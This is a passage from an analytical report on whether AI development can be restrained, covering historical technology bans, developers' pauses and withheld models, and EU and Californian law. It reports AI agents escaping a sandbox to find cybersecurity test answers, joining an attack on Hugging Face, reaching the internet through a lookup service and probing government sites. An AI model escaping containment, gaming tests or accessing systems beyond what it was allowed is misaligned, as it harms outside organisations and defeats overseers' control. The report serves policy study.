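In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys a much larger and looser collection of cases. Some are delays that nobody chose. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because no one had noticed this easy improvement sooner. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Early funding for symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, may have set back neural networks by decades.

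The abandoned projects are closer to restraint:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust" over an enemy.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.
- Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it.
- In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.
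- States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had begun or considered.

People gave up these projects for different reasons. Maas acknowledges that in some cases they thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Other projects ended because of political quarrels. The evidence points to real concern about risk, treaty obligations, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. Some of the explanations are also open to doubt. For example, the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation for the decline of electric cars after the 1900s than the one Maas gives, which is that petrol cars had a more masculine image and appealed to drivers who wanted to tour.

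DARPA's decision to stop funding one approach is the only case on the list that concerns AI, and it did little to restrain anyone because researchers elsewhere carried on. The nuclear programmes are the only cases in which many governments turned down a technology they knew would work.

### When bans hold

Sandberg compares bans on technology to find out why some succeeded and others failed. The successes include the 1977 convention against altering the weather as an act of war and a 1995 United Nations protocol against lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross praised the laser protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that no army had yet used in battle. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, most countries also banned human reproductive cloning, and those bans appear to have worked.

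Some restrictions have failed. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s could not stop people from sending code across borders. Producers of recreational drugs have survived decades of international policing and invent new substances to get around the law. File sharing continued despite heavy prosecution by the music and film industries.

Sandberg concludes that a ban can work under three conditions:

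1. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
2. Nobody wants it, or only a few people do.
3. There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved.

Sandberg does not rank these conditions, but some other examples suggest that a good point of control can hold back a technology despite strong demand. Online gambling is popular and needs no visible infrastructure. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, which kept an American market from growing even though some gamblers got round the rule. A point of control is much less useful if people can get what it blocks elsewhere. In 1996 Congress cut off federal money for research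 that destroys human embryos, and private funders and individual states paid for the work instead.

Weak demand explains several of the successes, which limits what we can learn from them. Sandberg attributes the ban on cloning to very low demand. Weather weapons never worked well enough to be of much use to an army. Cloud seeding, the milder technique behind them, lost most of its American government funding after a public outcry over its use in the Vietnam War, but local programmes continued to use it against drought (Maastricht University 2019, reporting research by Zahar Koretsky).

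Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight." The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them in secret. A breach can also come from one person. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, a practice that scientists around the world regarded as unacceptable. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, treats human gene editing as a success for restraint because countries have barely pursued it, even without a formal agreement.

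Both readings are right, because they concern different steps. He Jiankui's experiment supports the claim that somebody will do anything that can be done, and it came within about six years of the invention of the editing tool he used. But clinics did not start offering edited babies, so the technique never came into general use. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how easily others can repeat the first success. He's experiment produced three children but no product, whereas a secret AI project might produce a file that anyone could copy.

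### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, and "visibility" means how easily an outsider could notice the work.

| Case | Incentive | Substitutes | Visibility | How long restraint lasted | Breached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Huge for the world, moderate for one country | Yes, cutting emissions, at higher cost | High | About 50 years since the first proposals | Not at scale |
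| Nuclear power in Italy | Moderate | Yes, fossil fuels and renewables | High | Since 1990 | No new plants by 2023 |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Huge for the public, uncertain for companies | Yes, ordinary trials | High | Until several vaccines had approval | No, the one trial had permission |
| Blinding lasers | Weak | Yes, other weapons | Fairly high in use | Since 1995 | Partly, by lasers that dazzle |
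| Human gene editing in embryos | Moderate, with slow returns | Partly, embryo screening | Low | About 6 years | Yes, by He Jiankui |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Yes, other weapons | Low | Since 1972 on paper | Yes, by the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear weapons, in states that gave them up | Strong | Partly, a nuclear ally | Fairly high | Decades | About ten countries have them |
| Strong encryption | Strong | No | Very low | About 5 years | Yes, worldwide |

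In most of the cases where restraint lasted, work on the technology was easy to see and there was an acceptable substitute for it. Encryption work was hard to see and had no such substitute, and controls on it failed fastest. This pattern comes from only eight cases, which were chosen for this report, so it can't reliably predict what will happen with other technologies, but it fits Sandberg's conditions fairly well.

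AI needs two sets of ratings, because training a new frontier model is very different from copying one that already exists.

| Feature | Training a frontier model | Copying an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Very strong, and the developer expects to profit | Strong |
| Substitutes | Partial: older or narrower models | Partial: paid access to a company's model |
| Visibility | High for the building, low for its purpose | Very low |
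| Points of control | A few developers and chip suppliers | Few once the weights are public |
| Likely length of a ban | Possibly decades while chips remain scarce | Short |
| Risk of a breach | Moderate, and rising as costs fall | Close to certain |
| Nearest precedents | Nuclear weapons and nuclear power | Encryption and file sharing |

Frontier AI training needs enormous data centres and chips that very few factories can make, which makes it easier to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inspectors could track the chips largely because their manufacture is complex and centralised. The proposed agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and ways of making untracked chips, since either could undo the controls.

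But seeing a data centre does not show what its owner is doing there. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, whereas a data centre used to train a dangerous AI may look much like one used to update a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects that a halt to AI might therefore need more monitoring than other technologies have, and finds no perfect historical analogy for it.

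Of the factors rated, the strength of the incentive is the least favourable to restraint. Maas observes that governments and companies have found it easier to drop projects that were far from completion, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. A bomb programme earns nothing until it produces a bomb, whereas an AI company can sell each model on the way to AGI and use the revenue to attract money for the next.

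Policy makers may be less impressed by this incentive than engineers are. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the three case studies, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that officials have only other people's word that AGI will make a country rich, and that people have made similar claims about many other technologies. In 1973 the American government projected that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about 20%. Heninger's point is weaker in 2026 than when he made it, because AI has already solved problems that officials have heard of, but explosive growth is still only a prediction.

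Heninger also argues that stopping innovation is much easier than stopping imitation. An imitator already knows that the technology works and can see how someone else built it. Most new work in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and if regulation shuts down such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. After nuclear construction stalled in the United States, research slowed elsewhere too. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows an American design from the 1960s.

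AI can be especially hard to give up once it has been built, because some developers release open-weight models, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download. Each copy is a file, and inspectors could not hope to find them all. Running a very large model still takes expensive hardware, so chip controls could limit how many copies run and how fast, but they could not remove the copies already downloaded. Restraint on frontier training is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists.

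AI could also become harder to restrain. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Companies and small groups are also publishing research on how to train a model across many separate sites, which would make training harder to detect. Governments might then agree that restraint is necessary but no longer be able to impose it.

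AI also leaves less room for error than nuclear power does. Each additional nuclear plant adds a similar amount of waste and risk, so a country that builds a tenth as many avoids most of the danger. AI Impacts concedes that if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

### Forgotten technologies and unwanted ones

Successful restraint is easy to miss because it leaves little to see. Far fewer people have heard of death dust than of the atomic bomb, for example. Maas thinks that this leads people to underestimate how often restraint has happened, and that governments may have dropped other projects without leaving any public record. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies, describes a similar "innovation bias" among scholars, saying they have paid much more attention to how technologies rise than to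 how they fall.

When a state turns down a powerful weapon, it is not safe to assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Later observers tend to assume this, as a result of the first mistake, and sometimes they are right.

Some technologies that people could have built were never built because they weren't useful enough, so counting them as refusals would be a mistake. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb is an example. No state needed an explosion that large, and smaller warheads on accurate missiles were more useful, so its absence is weak evidence of self-control. The biggest bomb ever tested went off in 1961. Heninger suggests that limits on testing probably helped to stop bombs from getting more powerful, but the lack of a military use for bigger ones would have had much the same effect.

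Grace also observes that technologies can be delayed even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. This seems right for neglected ideas, but the example is much weaker evidence about AI, which already attracts more money than almost any other technology.

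Turning down a technology shows restraint, rather than indifference, only if people believed the technology was valuable. The best evidence comes from cases where refusal did visible harm. Germany shut down working reactors and burned more coal. According to Grace, American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These decisions may have been mistaken, and Grace and AI Impacts both think some were. But even mistaken refusals show that a society can give up real benefits to avoid a perceived danger, so it could also do this when the danger is real.

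Most of the evidence on how long such restraint can last is about pauses of around fifty years. Heninger considers this evidence useful for judging whether a hundred-year pause is possible, but says there is much less evidence about a thousand-year one. AI Impacts chose these cases partly because the restraint had held, so the typical ban probably lasts less than fifty years. The completion conjecture sets no date, so someone defending it can accept every case in the table.

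### Substitutes and the bomb

Barnett and his fellow founders of Mechanize reply more specifically that people gave up nuclear power only because they could burn coal, oil and gas instead. They say the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can do. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than any alternative, and which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit their spread. They add that Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that American controls on encryption collapsed within five years.

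This argument applies to all three of AI Impacts' cases, because each technology had a substitute. Countries could cut emissions instead of using geoengineering, burn gas instead of using nuclear power, and run ordinary vaccine trials, which for COVID-19 took about four months instead of two. The substitutes were worse and led to deaths, but nobody had to do without electricity or vaccines altogether. So these cases don't show what people would do if they had no substitute for the technology they were giving up.

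Nuclear weapons are a better test, but the evidence from them is less clear than Barnett and colleagues suggest. About ten countries have them, so if states began or considered 31 to 38 programmes, roughly 70% of those came to nothing or ended in disarmament. Many governments therefore turned down the technology that Mechanize picked as the hardest to refuse. The percentage is limited evidence of refusal, though, because some of the programmes never got beyond discussion, and many of the states that gave up had a nuclear-armed ally as a substitute. Japan and West Germany relied on American protection, and the United States pressed several of its allies not to build their own nuclear weapons. Sandberg similarly thinks the non-proliferation regime has depended more on political pressure than on law.

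An AGI treaty could not work quite this way. A state that gives up AGI can rely on an ally's AGI only if the ally has built one, so such an arrangement would not keep AGI from being built. The states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the number of owners small, but they did not stop the bomb from existing. For the first three steps of the inevitability claim, the first bomb is stronger evidence than all the later refusals. It is still an imperfect test, because nobody with authority over the Manhattan Project seriously tried to prevent the first bomb.

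The other examples from Barnett and colleagues have the same limitation. Printing presses, textile machines and encryption software all existed before governments tried to control them, so the examples show failed attempts to stop copying, which Heninger also regards as the harder task. They are good evidence that a government can't recall an open-weight model, but much weaker evidence that governments could not stop the few projects able to train something more capable. Nobody has yet made a determined attempt to prevent a technology that offered a quick and decisive advantage from appearing anywhere, so there is no direct historical evidence on the case that matters most.

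Drago answers that substitutes don't have to exist in advance, because people can develop them. He argues that the more harm a technology does, the bigger the market for something that does the same job more safely. His main example is renewable energy. File sharing, which is on Sandberg's list of failed bans, may be a better one. Prosecutors tried for years to suppress it and failed, but innovation in file sharing appears to have slowed once legal streaming became cheap and convenient.

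For AI, a substitute would have to satisfy the people who want AGI. Narrower systems could probably provide many of the medical and scientific benefits. They could also let a government refuse AGI without refusing all AI, which would be much easier to defend to voters. They would do less for an employer who wants to replace every worker, and still less for a general who fears that a rival will get AGI first. Drago's market can also be slow to respond. Solar panels took decades to compete with coal, and a harm that comes all at once would leave customers no time to look for something safer.

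The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes a different assumption, that humanity's ability to act together will stay as it is. He says humanity is not well coordinated now but has been becoming more so, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its technologies. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. Neither international nuclear inspectors nor a non-proliferation treaty existed in 1945, but both did within 25 years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that describes the years just after the war as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Those talks failed, and one lesson AI researchers draw from the failure is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

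Coordination can also get worse. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the nuclear order remarkably successful at limiting the number of nuclear states, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but argues that this order is now crumbling. The record of non-use is also hard to apply to AI. A nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without being fired, but an AI system has to run to earn money or deter anyone, so its owner has a reason to use it that the owner of a missile doesn't have.

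## What AI developers have built, withheld and released since 2023

AI developers have often said that they might one day have to hold back. Since 2023 they have had real chances to do so, and what they did is direct evidence about two of the five steps, motive and deployment. In those years no law required them to pause, rivals and investors pressed them to hurry, and no AI had caused a large-scale disaster. Their record can therefore show how companies behave under those conditions, but not how they would behave under binding rules or after a catastrophe.

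### The pause letter

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduces the text, in which the signatories complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 initial signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

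No major developer announced a pause. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. In April, Altman criticised the letter but said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, and it later said the largest version outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Both were weaker than GPT-4, so neither release broke the letter's terms.

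Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that same month, and it released its first chatbot in November. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because someone can sincerely want everybody to stop and still build if nobody else stops, as a player in a stag hunt would. The letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody had set up a way to verify one, so a company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors to stop too. The episode is good evidence that an appeal doesn't stop a race, but weak evidence about whether an enforceable agreement would, since nobody offered one.

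### Promises to pause at a danger threshold

Six months later, Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched thresholds of dangerous capability to safeguards. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic never announced a pause on those grounds. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards that the policy required. The promise therefore led Anthropic to have safeguards ready on time, which is arguably what a good threshold should do. We don't know whether Anthropic would have stopped if the safeguards had been late.

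Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, in particular if other developers made no similar commitments. Even so, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety commitments.

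Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company now recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. Its remaining promises depend on what competitors do:

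- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
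- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet this second test. In July Anthropic added that steady progress does not meet the test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

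None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries pessimists most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that without a policy. In terms of the race models, Anthropic has moved from promising restraint whatever its rivals do to promising it only when it would lose little by it or its rivals show restraint too. The newer promise is probably easier to keep, but the fate of the older one is the best example so far of competition leading a developer to abandon restraint, because Anthropic describes safety as its reason for existing and still gave the promise up in less than two and a half years.

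OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as "high" or "critical". The April 2025 edition required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had worked out suitable safeguards, but allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical level for hacking. A threshold does not firmly bind a company that can rewrite it upon reaching it, even if the new version turns out to be stricter.

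### Training runs that stopped

Developers interrupted training three times in the second half of 2026. The first interruption came after thousands of OpenAI's own agents escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, in July, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

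OpenAI's slowdown is the closest any developer has come to stopping a run because a model reached a danger threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the critical level. The two-week pause began in late July, but OpenAI did not announce until about 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra, as Constantin (2026) words it in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The attack probably caused the pause, and the threshold may then have prolonged the hold on the largest run. Since the attack would have been reason enough for both, we can't tell whether the threshold alone would have stopped anything.

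The second interruption came after OpenAI had improved its security. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models and also stopped running its most capable ones. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

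On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January. The delay did not follow an accident. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 15%, and probably by much less, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

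These interruptions show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing, and that it may do so even when its competitors haven't agreed to stop. That is more restraint than one would expect from the simplest version of "if we don't, they will". But OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, and OpenAI itself decided both times when its repairs were good enough. Delays this short can't falsify any forecast of AGI that allows a margin of a year.

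Anthropic, at least, doesn't intend to stop developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. A company that slows down for these reasons still wants to build AGI, so the motive step holds for it, but with a later date.

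Each time OpenAI's agents escaped, the company stopped, made repairs and started again within weeks. This is only weak evidence of what the company or its government would do after an accident that killed thousands of people, because the Hugging Face attack was an embarrassing break-in in which no one died.

### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had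 no plan yet. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026).

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October), Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter, urged employees who care about safety to quit.

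Whether resignations slow AI development depends on how easily companies can replace the people who leave. Losing one pretraining researcher among hundreds makes little difference. If most of the experienced ones left within a few months, which has not happened, the effect could be large, since competitors already offer extraordinary sums to hire such people.

There is also a case for staying. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice decided their choice, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, cautious employees can improve the industry by choosing where to work. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and he gives no figures. The approach also works only while companies differ in how safe they are, and Coxon complained that the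 two he knew did not differ enough.

Hubinger's position bears on the motive step, where Borretti hopes that governments and companies will stop wanting superintelligence once they understand the danger. Hubinger understands the danger and rates it higher than most people do, yet he stays at a company that is trying to build the most capable AI in the world. He works on making it safe, so he may well think his presence lowers the risk. But if many well-informed people reason the same way, they will keep working at AI companies despite knowing the danger.

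### Finished models that developers held back

A developer that has finished a model can still decide not to release it. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to the members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It was a general-purpose model but unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix these flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published a 244-page account of the model, which it had never done before for a model it wasn't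 selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic did not plan to make that model generally available but hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, according to a statement quoted by WaveSpeed. It did this by selling one model under two names. Claude Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky requests, and anyone can buy it. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The public therefore had a Mythos-class model within five months of the first announcement, but without its full abilities in hacking and biology.

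Those abilities were still restricted in version 5.2, in late 2026. The restriction has very little effect on ordinary customers. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. Anthropic has also approved more users, for example by adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing.

In early August, OpenAI delayed the wider release of Astra for a similar reason. It was concerned that the model might be able to find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). By early December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on public sale.

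On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model planned for the following week, saying that the company needed more safety tests and that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, the same day. OpenAI published its model on 5 August.

| Model | What the developer held back | How long | What a rival had in the meantime |
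|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Release of the weights | Less than 4 weeks after the announcement, July to August 2025 | Moonshot published Kimi K2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General sale | Never on general sale; a safeguarded successor within 5 months | OpenAI had Astra by August, but held it back too |
| Astra | Wider release | Less than 4 months, from August 2026 | Anthropic sold Fable 5.1, with hacking requests blocked |
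| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Full abilities in hacking and biology | Still in force in late 2026 | OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of hacking scenarios, about the same as Mythos 5.1, but the comparison is rough because each company ran the test with its own set of tasks.

In these cases a competitor usually had something similar within about four months, so a restriction by one company can't keep a capability scarce for long. A restriction can still be worthwhile, because four months is long enough to repair many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and later, unrestricted models can't exploit repaired flaws. Both companies also restricted their best hacking tools when they could have undercut each other by selling them to anyone. Their motive may have been partly commercial, since a company whose product helped criminals break into banks would face lawsuits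 and angry governments. This motive is weaker for a developer that publishes its weights and never learns who uses them.

Models withheld from the public may also be put to use. Large companies were working with Mythos Preview from the day it was announced. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI disabled it only after it had broken into another company's systems. The deployment step requires only that someone use the system, and someone did in each of these cases. A counterexample would be a developer that built a powerful system and never ran it, even internally. No leading developer is known to have done that with a finished frontier model.

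Safeguards sometimes make companies more willing to release a model, because a company that can block the worst requests has less reason to hold the rest of the model back. The extra computation isn't prohibitive either. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, better methods make up for that increase in about five weeks.

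### How fast people put AI to use

Releasing a system doesn't guarantee that many people will use it for anything important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

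Reported use of AI among large American companies fell in the summer of 2025, even as developers released several stronger models. The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the share that said yes fell from about 14% in June to about 12% in late August. The fall was small and brief, and it came before the agents of 2026, which can often finish a day's work on their own. The survey also doesn't count employees who used a chatbot for other purposes or without telling anyone. Still, if better models led directly to wider use, the share should have risen.

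Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly. A hospital or a bank has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, even with a better model. But slow adoption is compatible with the inevitability claim, and mainly gives societies more time to adapt or to write rules before they depend on AI.

AI companies can adopt a new model fastest because they can use it in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without having to persuade customers or wait for a procurement department. Anthropic's 14-day wait postpones this internal use. The organisational friction that Kapoor and colleagues describe could therefore slow AI's effects on everyone else for decades but do little to slow the development of more capable AI, where delay would matter most to the claim.

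Slow adoption by businesses could delay AI development by limiting developers' revenue. Developers are spending money on data centres because they expect businesses to buy what the data centres produce. If businesses take ten years to reorganise around AI and investors will wait only five, the money for the next generation of models may run out before anyone builds AGI, even though nobody decided against building it.

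## Laws and treaties that could stop or withdraw an AI system

Companies chose how long the pauses of 2026 lasted. A government can order a company to stop and punish it for refusing, so the law could stop a developer without relying on its goodwill. But the third step of the inevitability claim fails only if such orders reach every actor able to build AGI. Europe and America wrote their current AI laws mainly to make products safer and companies more transparent. Only some proposals, none of them adopted, are meant to stop every such actor.

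### What the European Union can withdraw

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments that added this ban also delayed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. None of these rules limits how capable a general-purpose model may be.

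The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also applies to customers who already have the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. The law firm WSGR gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

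A recall is a last resort. The European Commission prefers to begin with technical talks, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider can also avoid a formal measure by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Ten days after that, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw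 or even recall AI models", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg News, still described investigations as upcoming. By then the Commission had not announced the restriction, withdrawal or recall of any general-purpose model.

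The Act may not cover these incidents at all. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption applies to testing. If they are right, the Commission could recall a finished product but could not stop the experiments that lead to AGI. However, the European Commission says that developers must report a model once they realise it will be among the most advanced. Officials might therefore at least learn of a dangerous project early.

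The EU AI Act's greater limitation is that it covers only the European market. A company shut out of that market would lose a lot of revenue, but it could keep training models in California and selling them everywhere else. A recall would also achieve little against an open-weight model. The Act is therefore much better suited to withdrawing a product than to preventing a capability from being developed.

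### California's shutdown bill and what replaced it

Most of the leading companies are American, so American law could do more. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, including every copy the developer controlled. The bill left the decision to shut a model down mostly to the developer, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court to step in.

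Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models could be just as dangerous.

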